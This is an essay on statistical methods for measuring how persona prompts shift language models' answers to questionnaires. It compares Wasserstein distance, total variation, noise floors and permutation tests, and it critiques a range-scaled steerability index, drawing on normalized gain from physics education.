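A distance that ignores the order of the options is suitable when they have no order. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare a model's next-word probabilities after a prompt with identity cues and after a neutral prompt, and the words in a vocabulary have no order. When a questionnaire has both ordered and unordered options, researchers can choose the distance by question type. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond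 Marginal Distributions* (2026) both use total variation for unordered options and the Wasserstein distance for ordered ones.

### The Wasserstein distance

The 1-Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least total movement of probability (amount times distance) that turns one distribution into the other. On an ordered scale, it has a simple formula. Let *P*ₖ be the share of baseline answers at or below option *k*, and *Q*ₖ the same share under the persona prompt. On a scale with *n* options,

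scaled Wasserstein distance = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|, for *k* from 1 to *n* − 1

At baseline, 30 percent of the answers lie below the boundary between options 2 and 3. Under model A's persona prompt, only 10 percent do, so 20 percent must cross the boundary, however the answers are moved. Adding up the crossings at all the boundaries gives the total movement in steps. Dividing by *n* − 1, the number of steps, makes the maximum 1, which a model reaches only if all its answers move from one end of the scale to the other.

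The baseline's cumulative shares are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and model A's are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9 steps, or 0.225 after dividing by four. Model B's cumulative shares are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Its absolute differences from the baseline are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 1.0 steps, or 0.25 after dividing by four.

| Measure | Respects answer order? | Carries a sign? | Model A | Model B |
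|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (steps) | yes | yes | +0.9 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance, one axis (steps) | yes | no | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total variation | no | no | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | no | no | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Scaled Wasserstein distance | yes | no | 0.225 | 0.25 |

Model B's lead is smallest on the Wasserstein distance because the probability that moves shifts fewer steps on average than in model A. This average is the Wasserstein distance divided by the total variation, which is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 steps, for model A and 1.0/0.6, or 1.67 steps, for model B.

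Survey researchers like the Wasserstein distance because it takes the order of the answers into account. As Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) point out in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, it counts a change from "strongly agree" to "agree" as smaller than a change to "strongly disagree", whereas Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence treat the two alike. But it assumes equal steps between answers, as Bućan and colleagues do when they score their labels. A researcher who rejects this assumption can multiply each term by the width of its step, but the distance then depends on the widths chosen. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence do not depend on spacing.

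### When the distance equals the shift in the mean

For model A, the Wasserstein distance before scaling is 0.9 steps, exactly the difference in means. The reason is that the mean of a distribution on a scale from 1 to *n* equals *n* minus the sum of its first *n* − 1 cumulative shares. The baseline's cumulative shares add up to 2, for example, and 5 − 2 = 3. If one subtracts the baseline mean from the steered mean, *n* cancels and leaves

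difference in means = Σ (*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ)

This is the Wasserstein sum without the absolute values. The two measures are therefore equal if the differences *P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ are all positive or zero, and differ only in sign if they are all negative or zero. In both cases, one cumulative distribution is never below the other, which statisticians call *stochastic dominance*. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (2021) proves the equality for continuous scores as well.

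The equality fails when some of the differences are positive and others negative, because they at least partly cancel in the difference in means but not in the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is therefore always at least as large as the absolute difference in means. For model B, the four differences are −0.3, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.3, so the mean does not change but the distance is one full step.

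*Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (2022) gives the distance a sign by dropping the absolute values. The formula above then reduces to the difference in means, so this "signed Wasserstein distance" can be zero for two different distributions, as it is for one of the paper's pairs.

The equality can also fail when a persona prompt makes the answers more uniform. Suppose the model from the example now answers "agree" every time. Its mean rises from 3 to 4, but its Wasserstein distance is 1.2 steps, because the tenth of its answers that were at "strongly agree" have moved down to "agree". This case is probably more common than model B's. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* found that persona prompts reduced the variety of a model's answers in every subgroup it tested, partly because the model often collapsed onto a single option.

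A researcher can measure movement in each direction by adding up the positive and negative differences separately. The positive sum gives the movement to the right, and the size of the negative sum gives the movement to the left. Model A moved 0.9 steps right and none left, Model B moved 0.5 steps each way, and the model that always agrees moved 1.1 steps right and 0.1 left. Readers can calculate both the Wasserstein distance and the difference in means from these two numbers, because the distance in steps is their sum and the difference in means is the rightward movement minus the leftward. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) develops a more elaborate way to split the distance into parts for shift and spread.

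Subtracting one distribution's distance to a pole from the other's also recovers a direction. Miehling and colleagues build their range-scaled index on Wasserstein distances to a pole.

### One question at a time or all together

The same formula can give very different results depending on whether the researcher pools scores across questions or compares them question by question. Suppose agreement is the conservative answer to each of two questions. At baseline, a model strongly agrees with the first and strongly disagrees with the second, and under a persona prompt it does the reverse. The pooled distribution is unchanged, so every distance is zero. Measuring each question separately and averaging gives a scaled Wasserstein distance of 1, the maximum. The average of the two differences in means is still zero, because the shifts have opposite signs.

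Averaging over questions detects the most change, but it also counts movement that has nothing to do with the persona's politics. Wedgwood and colleagues average this way and therefore report the size of a shift separately from its direction. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, to four models. When they asked GPT-5.4 to answer as a person from a given country, its answers moved by an average of 0.193 on a scale from 0 to 1, but came only 0.031 closer to the answers of people in that country. Wedgwood and colleagues also calculate a signed shift, the kind of number a steerability index needs, on ten thematic axes, such as religiosity or trust in institutions.

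### The noise floor

The distance between two sets of answers from the same unsteered model is almost never zero, because by chance a few more answers fall on one option in the first set and on another in the second. Over many repetitions, differences in means average out to zero because some are positive and some negative, but distances cannot be negative, so their average stays above zero. The average distance between two samples from the same source is called the *noise floor*.

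The floor can be high with small samples. For two samples of ten answers each from the example's baseline, the scaled Wasserstein distance averages about 0.13, more than half of model A's true 0.225. Total variation averages about 0.32, not far below model A's 0.4. With 100 answers per sample, the floors fall to about 0.04 and 0.11. They shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving them takes four times as many answers.

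Distances between centroids also have a noise floor, which rises with the number of axes. If every axis had the standard deviation of 4.7 points that Bućan and colleagues' data show for DeepSeek's economic score, and the errors were independent, the centroids of two sets of ten runs with the same prompt would be about 2.6 points apart on two axes and about 4 on four.

Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, examines this problem in political science research that uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the opinions of citizens and their representatives. In a few recent studies, researchers report a *bootstrap* interval, which they get by redrawing samples from their own data many times and seeing how much the distance varies. Hung shows that this doesn't remove the bias. The redrawn samples come from data that already contain the chance differences, so the bootstrap distances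 cluster around a value that is too high. An interval that excludes zero isn't evidence of a real difference, because zero is the lowest value a distance can take.

Hung recommends a *permutation test* instead. Applied to a persona prompt, it works as follows. The researcher pools the baseline and steered answers, shuffles the labels "baseline" and "steered" at random, keeps the two group sizes as they were, and calculates the distance between the shuffled groups. If the prompt has no effect, the labels are arbitrary, and the real distance should look like the shuffled ones. After *B* shuffles, the p-value is

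*p* = (1 + number of shuffled distances at least as large as the observed one) / (*B* + 1)

The average of the shuffled distances estimates the noise floor. *Open CDLM* (2026) notes that the smallest possible p-value with *B* shuffles is 1/(*B* + 1), or 0.001 with 999 shuffles. In Hung's simulations, the test had a false-positive rate of 4.4 to 5.1 percent, close to the nominal 5 percent. With two-dimensional scores, it detected a shift of a tenth of the range on both dimensions in 83 percent of cases, but a shift of a twentieth in only 25 percent. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that a prompt had no effect.

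The choice of what to shuffle matters as much as the number of shuffles. Shuffling single answers assumes that they are independent, but answers from the same run of a questionnaire may depend on each other, for instance because earlier answers remain in the model's context. Shuffling whole runs is then safer. Ten baseline and ten steered runs can be divided into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, which is more than enough for the test. If the study uses several paraphrases of each question, all runs of a paraphrase should be relabelled together. Otherwise, the test will treat repeated runs of one wording as separate evidence.

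A simpler method is to split the baseline runs into two halves and measure the distance between them. The floor then comes only from unsteered answers, whereas the permutation test pools them with steered answers, and a persona prompt may widen the spread of that pool. For model B, pooling raises the estimated floor by about a fifth. But Hung points out that the halves are smaller than the samples in the real comparison, so the distance between them is too large. With ten runs per condition, each half has five runs, and the noise floor is about 40 percent higher than for two groups of ten. Running the baseline twice, each time with as many runs as the steered condition, solves this problem. *Open CDLM* uses this kind of control when it compares real texts with a second sample of real texts of equal size.

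Debevc and colleagues read the answer probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so repeating a prompt gives the same scores. Their results still depend on the language, wording and answer format, so the useful way to split the data in such a study is to divide the prompt variants randomly in half.

Wedgwood and colleagues ran a control that shows how much scores can move without a persona. Their 21,008 responses work out to one answer per model, prompt, country and question, so random variation cannot average out within a question. When asked questions in the local language with no mention of a country, GPT-5.4 moved 0.137 from its English baseline, about 70 percent of the 0.193 it moved when told to answer as a person from that country. The language itself may change a model's answers, so the 0.137 is not a pure noise floor, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole 0.193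 to the persona.

Subtracting the noise floor from the observed distance is about right when the true distance is zero, but it removes too much when the shift is clear. With 100 answers per sample, model A's Wasserstein distance would average very close to its true value of 0.225, since random variation hardly ever changes the sign of a large difference. Subtracting 0.04 would make the estimate worse. Hung subtracts the floor, sets negative values to zero, and warns that the result is not an unbiased estimate of the true distance. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) subtracts it using 999 random partitions, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the shuffled distances. This quotient grows with the number of answers even if the model's behavior stays the same.

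It seems better to report the distance next to its noise floor. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to comparing a model's outputs under an original and an altered prompt. It uses the observed distance to measure the size of the effect and a permutation test to check whether chance could explain that distance.

### What changes when researchers swap distances

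The best evidence on what happens when one distance is swapped for another comes from studies that compare a model's answers with those of real people rather than with a baseline. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used both total variation and the Wasserstein distance on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. It tested three pairs of open models, each pairing a base model, trained only to continue text, with a version trained further to follow instructions. Its main result was that, when the models answered as survey participants, the base models came closer to the human answers in every comparison, and this held for both distances.

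Other results depended on which distance was used. The base models beat a benchmark that gives every option the same probability in 20 of 21 comparisons on the Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 on total variation. Grief-Albert and colleagues infer that the base models often miss the exact shares but put the probability near the right answers. Qwen3-14B was also closer to the human answers than Olmo-3-32B on total variation (0.263 against 0.274) but further away on the Wasserstein distance (0.457 against 0.443). Gaps this small may be due to chance.

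Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, ranked three ways of expressing a model's answers: its next-token probabilities, a verbalized distribution in which the model writes a percentage for each option, and a weighted mixture of the two. Each method's score was the share of questions on which its top answer matched the model's most probable next token, minus the distance to the human answers. They tested six models on three sets of questions, so each comparison had 18 cases.

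With total variation, the mixture came first in 17 of 18 cases under persona prompts and in all 18 when the prompt contained example questions with the group's real answers. Liu and colleagues then refitted the mixture using the scaled Wasserstein distance. It came first in 13 of the persona cases and 16 of the example-question cases, and trailed by at most 0.007 in the rest. They conclude that the result holds with either distance, which is fair for the mixture.

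The order of the other two methods was less stable. In their tables, the verbalized distribution beat the next-token probabilities under persona prompts in six of 18 cases on total variation and in none on the Wasserstein distance. With example questions, it won three cases on total variation and none on the Wasserstein distance. For GPT-4.1, changing the distance reversed the order on all three sets of questions under both kinds of prompt. The change of distance alone caused these reversals, because neither method requires fitting and the part of the score that measures agreement with the model's top answer does not depend on the distance. Liu and colleagues attribute them to next-token probabilities concentrating on one option, usually next to the most common human answer. Total variation counts nearly all of that probability as misplaced, while the Wasserstein distance counts it as one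 step off.

The same effect could change how models rank by displacement. Suppose a persona prompt moves all of one model's answers from "neutral" to "agree", giving a total variation of 1 and a scaled Wasserstein distance of 0.25. The prompt moves 60 percent of another model's answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and leaves the rest unchanged, which gives 0.6 on both measures. The first model is therefore more steerable by total variation but less steerable by the Wasserstein distance. Averaging two distances does not resolve this kind of disagreement. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances with equal weight. If both run from 0 to 1, the two models get nearly equal composite scores, 0.625 and 0.615, even though their answers moved in very different ways.

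## Scaling the shift by the full range between the poles

A shift of 0.9 steps on a five-point answer scale and a shift of 7 points on the Political Compass are in different units. A range-scaled index removes the units by dividing each shift by the distance between the poles. Miehling and colleagues define two indices for each dimension. γ⁺ measures how far a prompt in the positive direction raises the score, and γ⁻ measures how far a prompt in the negative direction lowers it.

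### The formula step by step

The calculation uses the baseline profile *p*, the beta distribution fitted to the model's unsteered answers, and the steered profile *p*ₖ⁺, fitted to its answers after *k* principles in the positive direction. It also uses two hypothetical profiles, which are the poles of the dimension. The positive pole, *p̂*⁺, which Miehling and colleagues call maximally steered, is the profile a model would have if it answered every profiling question in the positive direction. The negative pole, *p̂*⁻, is the equivalent for the negative direction.

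If the starting values are 0.5 and each profile has 50 questions, as the published baselines suggest, the poles have means of about 0.010 and 0.990 rather than 0 and 1. Consistent with this, none of the 192 published baselines (six models on 32 dimensions) is above 0.990.

The Wasserstein distance from the baseline to the positive pole, W(*p*, *p̂*⁺), is the headroom in that direction. Miehling and colleagues call it the steering capacity. The distance from the steered profile to the same pole, W(*p*ₖ⁺, *p̂*⁺), is the *remaining distance*. The indices are

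γ⁺ = [W(*p*, *p̂*⁺) − W(*p*ₖ⁺, *p̂*⁺)] / W(*p̂*⁺, *p̂*⁻)

γ⁻ = [W(*p*, *p̂*⁻) − W(*p*ₖ⁻, *p̂*⁻)] / W(*p̂*⁺, *p̂*⁻)

The numerator is how much closer the prompt has brought the model to the pole, calculated as the headroom minus the remaining distance. The denominator is the distance between the two poles.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a baseline score of 0.584 on "politically-conservative", which is 0.990 − 0.584 = 0.406 from the positive pole. Suppose prompting it with a set of conservative principles raises the score to 0.780. The distance to the pole is then 0.210, so the prompt has reduced that distance by 0.196. Dividing by the pole-to-pole distance of 0.980 gives a γ⁺ of 0.20.

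Suppose the same principles had lowered the score to 0.486. The remaining distance would be 0.504, which is more than the headroom, and γ⁺ would be −0.098/0.980, or −0.10. A negative index means that the model moved away from the pole the prompt aimed at. If a prompt against conservatism lowers the score, the model has moved toward the negative pole as requested, and γ⁻ is positive.

Both distances in the numerator lie between zero and the pole-to-pole distance, so the index lies between −1 and 1. A model scores 1 only if it moves all the way from the opposite pole to the one the prompt aims at, and −1 only if it starts at the pole the prompt aims at and reverses every answer.

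### Why the index is a shift in the mean

The Wasserstein distance equals the difference in means when one distribution stochastically dominates the other. That condition always holds between a maximally steered profile and any other profile from the same questions. If a model switches one answer from negative to positive, α rises and β falls, and the whole curve moves to the right. The profile with every answer positive is therefore at least as far right as any other at every point of the scale. Each distance in the formula becomes a difference in means, the mean of the pole cancels in the numerator, and what remains is

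γ⁺ = (steered mean − baseline mean) / (mean of *p̂*⁺ − mean of *p̂*⁻)

For γ⁻, the numerator is the baseline mean minus the steered mean.

The formula reduces further. Let *S* be the total confidence weight of the profiling questions, *A* the weight of those the model answered in the positive direction at baseline, and *A*ₖ the same weight after steering. With starting values of 0.5, the baseline mean is (0.5 + *A*)/(1 + *S*) and the pole-to-pole distance is *S*/(1 + *S*). Substituting these gives

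γ⁺ = (*A*ₖ − *A*)/*S*

The starting values have dropped out. The index is simply the net share of questions, weighted by label confidence, on which the prompt switched the model's answer to the positive side. With 50 questions, each switch is worth about 0.02, so the index of 0.20 in the example is a net gain of ten answers. (The result is exact if the baseline and steered profiles use the same questions. The benchmark draws questions at random, so two profiles may differ slightly in total weight.)

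The index therefore does not detect changes in spread, even though it is built on Wasserstein distances. The two models from the previous section show this on a five-point scale. Suppose the conservative pole is a model that always answers "strongly agree". The baseline, with a mean of 3.0, is 2 steps from that pole. Model A's steered answers, with a mean of 3.9, are 1.1 steps away, which gives an index of 0.9/4, or 0.225. Model B's steered answers split toward both ends but still have a mean of 3.0, so they are still 2 steps away and the index is zero. An auditor who cares about polarized answers needs a separate measure.

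The reduction fails if a model can move past the pole. Suppose a researcher places the right-hand pole of the Political Compass at +6 because the most conservative persona in an earlier study averaged +6. If a prompt moves one model to +8 and another to +4, both are 2 points from the pole and get the same index. Miehling and colleagues avoid this problem because they define the poles by the answers a model could give.

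### The ceiling set by the baseline

A prompt can move the model no further than the pole, so the highest possible γ⁺ is the headroom divided by the pole-to-pole distance. The same holds for γ⁻, and the two maximums always add up to 1 because the two headrooms together make up the whole scale.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.990 on "politically-liberal" without steering. If the scale ended at 1, no prompt could give it a γ⁺ above 0.01. With the pole at 0.990, the ceiling is zero because the model already answered every question in the liberal direction. The table gives the ceilings for this and five other dimensions, calculated from the published baselines with poles at 0.010 and 0.990. Placing the poles at 0 and 1 would change each ceiling by at most 0.01.

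| Dimension (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | Baseline | Highest possible γ⁺ | Highest possible γ⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| politically-liberal | 0.990 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| agreeableness | 0.978 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| politically-conservative | 0.584 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| risk-seeking | 0.477 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| psychopathy | 0.270 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| subscribes-to-moral-nihilism | 0.206 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

These ceilings depend on the questionnaire as well as the model. A ceiling of zero means that none of the model's answers to the questions in the dataset could become more liberal. The model might still reject more radical statements, and if it did, a questionnaire that included them would give it a higher ceiling.

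### Does the index allow a uniform comparison?

Miehling and colleagues write that their indices allow "a uniform comparison of prompt steerability across models and dimensions" because the indices take the baseline into account. They also give two reasons why a model may move only a little in some direction: it may already be close to that end of the scale, or it may resist the prompt even though it has room to move. The index does not separate these two causes, as a uniform comparison should. A γ⁺ of 0.01 can come from a model that switched its last available answer, or from one that had 25 answers left to switch and changed almost none of them.

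The paper's explanation of the index does not quite match its formula. It says that the indices describe how far a profile moves "relative to its steering capacity". That would mean dividing by the steering capacity, so that a model that used all of its headroom would score 1. The published formula divides by the pole-to-pole distance instead, so such a model scores only its ceiling. The steering capacity appears only in the numerator, where another term is subtracted from it. Dividing by the steering capacity gives the headroom share, which has its own problems near the poles.

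The pole-to-pole distance is nearly the same for every model and dimension in this benchmark, about 0.98, so dividing by it makes each shift about 2 percent larger and rarely changes the order of two results. Dividing helps when scales differ in length, but it doesn't adjust for a model's baseline.

On extraversion, Phi-3-mini has a baseline of 0.923, so a prompt for extraversion can switch only about three of its 50 answers, and its shift has a ceiling of 0.07. Phi-3-medium has a baseline of 0.505, with about 25 answers to switch and a ceiling of 0.49. If the prompt switched every available answer in Phi-3-mini but only a fifth of those in Phi-3-medium, the scores would be 0.07 and 0.10, and the less responsive model would rank higher. A prompt against extraversion would give Phi-3-mini the advantage, because its ceiling in that direction is 0.93 and Phi-3-medium's is 0.51.

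The same difficulty arises when comparing dimensions within one model. Phi-3-mini's γ⁺ could reach 0.89 on psychopathy, where its baseline is 0.116, but could not rise above 0 on agreeableness, where its baseline is 0.990. A higher γ⁺ on psychopathy would therefore not show that the model takes on a psychopathic persona more readily than an agreeable one.

In a political audit, the effect could be mistaken for bias. A model with a baseline economic score of −4 on the Political Compass can reach an index of at most 14/20, or 0.70, to the right and 6/20, or 0.30, to the left. Even if left-wing and right-wing prompts each moved it all the way to the pole, its index would be more than twice as high for the right. An auditor might then wrongly report that the model favours conservative users.

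### What speaks for the index

For some purposes the ceiling is an advantage. A company considering a system prompt wants to know how much it will change the answers users see. If the model's baseline is already close to the most liberal score the questionnaire allows, a liberal persona can change very little, and the index will correctly be near zero. The headroom share can be 1 for the same model if the prompt switches its only remaining non-liberal answer, which would mislead the company about the size of the change.

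The index is also stable. One miscoded answer out of 50 changes it by about 0.02, whether the model starts near a pole or in the middle. The denominator depends on the questions, not the model's behaviour, so random variation in the baseline cannot make it very small and inflate the index.

The third advantage of this scaling is that index values can be added. If one prompt raises a model's score by 0.15 of the scale and a longer version raises it by another 0.10, the index for the longer prompt is 0.25. The average over many dimensions is the net share of all questions on which the answers moved in the prompted direction, apart from small differences in weight. Adding γ⁺ and γ⁻ cancels the baseline and leaves the distance between the two steered means as a share of the scale. A baseline near one pole lowers the maximum of one index and raises that of the other by the same amount, so if one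 model has higher values than another on both indices, its baseline cannot explain the difference.

The objection to the index is strongest when a researcher reports one direction on one dimension and treats the result as a property of the model. It is weaker for averages over many dimensions, where high and low baselines partly offset each other, and weaker still if the report gives both indices and the baseline. Readers can then work out the ceilings and distinguish a model that had no room to shift from one that did not respond to the prompt.

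### A scale without poles

The ceiling exists because an answer can switch only once. Researchers who steer a model by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, often use a score without a ceiling. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) takes pairs of positive and negative answers and averages the difference between the activations they produce. It then adds a multiple of this average difference to the model's activations and measures the model's preference by the *logit difference*, the logarithm of the odds of the positive answer against the negative one. Steerability is the slope of the best-fit line of the average logit difference against the multiple.

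Log-odds have no upper limit, so they can still rise when a model already gives the positive answer every time. A rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 adds only 0.41. An index based on average probabilities would count these as 0.01 and 0.10. Miehling and colleagues already calculate the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for every question, but they keep only its sign. They could report the average change in log-odds alongside γ⁺ without rerunning any model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on "politically-liberal", this would show whether a liberal prompt had any effect beyond the answers it switched.

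However, removing the ceiling makes the score harder to interpret. A rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91, yet hardly any user would notice it. The slope is also harder to compare across models, because the activation difference that counts as one unit of steering varies in size between them. Log-odds are better for testing whether a model responds to a prompt at all, and a range-scaled index is better for measuring how much its answers change.

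### Results for the models of 2024

Miehling and colleagues tested six small models: Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, IBM's Granite-7b-lab and Granite-13b-chat-v2, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced all six. The team concluded that prompts could steer many models of the time only to a limited degree, and attributed this to skewed baselines and a difference in how far prompts could move the models in each direction.

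The summary of a single principle's effect covers the six models and four groups of dimensions. Its indices for the negative direction have a minus sign, although the formula makes a successful negative shift positive. The minus sign marks the direction of the shift, not a failure to steer.

The models moved further in the negative direction than in the positive one. The published baselines suggest that much of this difference could come from how much room the models had to move in each direction. The next table gives each model's average baseline over all 32 dimensions and the highest average index it could reach if prompts always moved it to the pole.

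| Model | Average baseline | Baselines above 0.9 (of 32) | Highest possible average γ⁺ | Highest possible average γ⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.749 | 13 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.705 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Granite-7b-lab | 0.676 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Granite-13b-chat-v2 | 0.722 | 11 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.753 | 16 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.706 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

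In 66 of the 192 cases, the baseline was above 0.9, so γ⁺ could not reach 0.1. No baseline was below 0.1. Averaged over all six models, the largest possible shift is 0.28 in the positive direction and 0.72 in the negative. If the models had moved through the same share of the available range in both directions, the average shift would have been 2.6 times as large in the negative direction. A smaller ratio would suggest that the models moved through a larger share of the range when the prompt was positive.

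The result also depends on how the dimensions are labelled. Most of the positive directions in the dataset are traits that developers train models to show, such as agreeableness, an interest in science and a desire to make people more honest. Of the 192 baselines, 152 lie above the midpoint. If "agreeableness" were replaced with "disagreeableness", γ⁺ and γ⁻ would swap, and the models would look easier to steer in the positive direction on that dimension. These models had more room to move away from their trained character than further into it, which doesn't mean that language models in general are easier to steer negatively.

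A fairer test of asymmetry uses dimensions on which a model starts near the middle. Phi-3-medium has baselines of 0.505 on extraversion and 0.504 on "politically-conservative", so its scores can move almost equally far in either direction. If equally strong prompts moved them further one way than the other, lack of room could not be the reason.

Miehling and colleagues also found that more sophisticated models tended to be more steerable, and suggested a link to the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which also tends to improve with size. Differences in how much room the scores have to move could explain part of this pattern, but only in one direction for each pair of models. Phi-3-medium has a higher average ceiling for γ⁺ than Phi-3-mini, as does Llama-3.1 compared with Llama-3, but both have lower ceilings for γ⁻. Granite shows the opposite pattern, with less room in the positive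 direction in the larger model.

Later work on political axes supports the link between steerability and model size. Debevc and colleagues found that larger models' positions under different personas were further apart, most clearly within Google's Gemma family. More detailed persona descriptions moved the larger models further toward the ends of the economic axis but had no such effect on models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

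The authoritarian-left persona worked much better on the economic axis than on the social one. Refusals don't explain the difference, because the models almost always answered, and lack of room probably doesn't either. The usual libertarian baseline leaves more room to move toward the authoritarian pole than away from it, so the models could have scored high on a range-scaled index by moving that way. Their failure to do so is better evidence of resistance than a low score from a baseline already near the target pole.

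The index measures how far the tested prompts moved the model, not the furthest it can move. Miehling and colleagues studied prompting because most users cannot retrain a model or alter its activations, though they note that those methods are generally more effective. They also cite a theorem by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that, if language models reason in a Bayesian way, then for any behaviour a model already shows, there is a prompt that can amplify it. The theorem doesn't show how to find that prompt, and twenty principles drawn at random may not come close to it. An index of 0.20 means that a model can move at least that far, while the ceiling is the furthest any prompt could move it on the same questions.

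As Miehling and colleagues acknowledge, the index also treats each dimension separately. Andy Liu, Mona Diab and Daniel Fried (2024) found that models were harder to steer toward personas with unusual combinations of traits. Separate indices cannot reveal this, because a model might move easily on each of two dimensions when prompted about one at a time but not when prompted about both together. They also don't measure a prompt's side effects. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found that when models rewrote texts to meet a user's goals, they also changed attributes of the text that they should have left alone. Better prompts, choosing the best of several drafts and further training helped to varying degrees, but the side effects remained a problem.

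## Scaling the shift by the room left on the scale

A headroom share divides a model's shift by the distance it still had left to move. If *b* is the baseline mean, *s* is the steered mean and *P* is the pole the prompt aims at, then

headroom share = (*s* − *b*) / (*P* − *b*)

A share of 1 means the model reached the pole, and a negative share means it moved away. The share equals the range-scaled index divided by its ceiling, so a model no longer gets a low score just because it started near the pole. In the extraversion example, Phi-3-mini had a range-scaled index of 0.07 and Phi-3-medium had 0.10. Their headroom shares are 1 and 0.2, which ranks Phi-3-mini, the more responsive model, first.

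### Normalized gain in physics teaching

Education researchers have long had the same problem, because a student who scores 80 percent before a course can gain at most 20 points from it. One solution is to divide the gain by the largest gain possible. Bao (2006), in *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations*, traces this formula to Frank Gery, who proposed it in 1972 as a "gap-closing measure". Physics teachers know it as *normalized gain*, mostly because of Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*. Hake calculated it from class average scores in 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students, who took a multiple-choice test of basic concepts before and after the course. The average was 0.23 for the 14 traditional courses and 0.48 for the 48 courses with "interactive engagement", meaning activities that give students immediate feedback.

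Hake supported the formula with data. Classes with higher initial scores tended to gain fewer points (correlation −0.49), but initial score was almost uncorrelated with normalized gain (+0.02). He concluded that normalized gain allows a fair comparison of classes that start at different levels. An auditor could check a steerability study the same way, by correlating headroom shares with baselines across models. Random error in the baselines would bias this check, because a baseline measured too high makes the share too low.

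### Does the formula remove the effect of the baseline?

Some other researchers got different results from Hake. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues analysed scores from 4,551 students in 89 courses in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) and concluded that normalized gain favours groups with high initial scores. They also cite a study in which men gained more than women by this measure but not by any other. They report that an earlier analysis by Jeffrey Marx and Karen Cummings found a bias in favour of low initial scores. PhysPort's guide for physics teachers, *Normalized gain*, describes a meta-analysis that found no correlation between normalized gain and initial scores.

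Coletta and Steinert replied to Nissen and colleagues that the apparent bias came from variables missing from the analysis. Well-prepared students may start higher and also learn more, which would produce a real correlation without any bias in the formula. The same could happen in steerability studies. If larger models have more extreme baselines and also follow prompts better, their headroom shares will correlate with their baselines even if the formula is unbiased.

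What counts as fair depends on how a prompt works. Suppose that it switches each answer not yet on the target side with the same probability, say 0.3. The headroom share will then average 0.3 at every baseline. But suppose instead that the prompt multiplies the odds of a positive answer by a constant *m*. On a scale from 0 to 1, some algebra gives

headroom share = (*m* − 1)*b* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*b*)

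which rises with the baseline. The table shows the result for a prompt that triples the odds.

| Baseline | Steered score | Shift | Headroom share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The prompt has the same effect on the odds in each row, but the model with the highest baseline looks the most steerable by headroom share and the least steerable by plain shift. If prompts act on the odds, both measures are biased by the baseline. I know of no general reason why prompts should act on the remaining answers instead.

 

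In *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024) defend normalized gain partly as a way to estimate learning rates. Nissen and colleagues compare it with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of the scores. That works for students, whose scores vary because people differ, but a language model's scores vary between runs mainly because of the sampling temperature. Near a temperature of zero, the standard deviation is almost zero, so *d* becomes very large even if the shift is the same. A researcher who wants to use *d* would need a standard deviation from another source, such as scores on paraphrased questions.

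### When a prompt backfires

The headroom share can't exceed 1 if the pole is the end of the scale, but it has no fixed minimum. Suppose a model has a baseline of +8 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and a conservative prompt moves it to +2. Its headroom share is −6/2, or −3. If the same prompt moves another model from −4 to −10, the shift is also six points, but the share is −6/14, or −0.43. A single value of −3 can dominate an average over many axes.

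Marx and Cummings (2007), in *Normalized change*, solve this by dividing a gain by the largest possible gain and a loss by the largest possible loss. The model that fell from +8 to +2 could have fallen 18 points, so its normalized change is −6/18, or −0.33. The measure runs from −1 to +1. Marx and Cummings exclude students who score 0 percent on both tests or 100 percent on both, and the same rule could exclude a model that scores at the same end of the scale both times.

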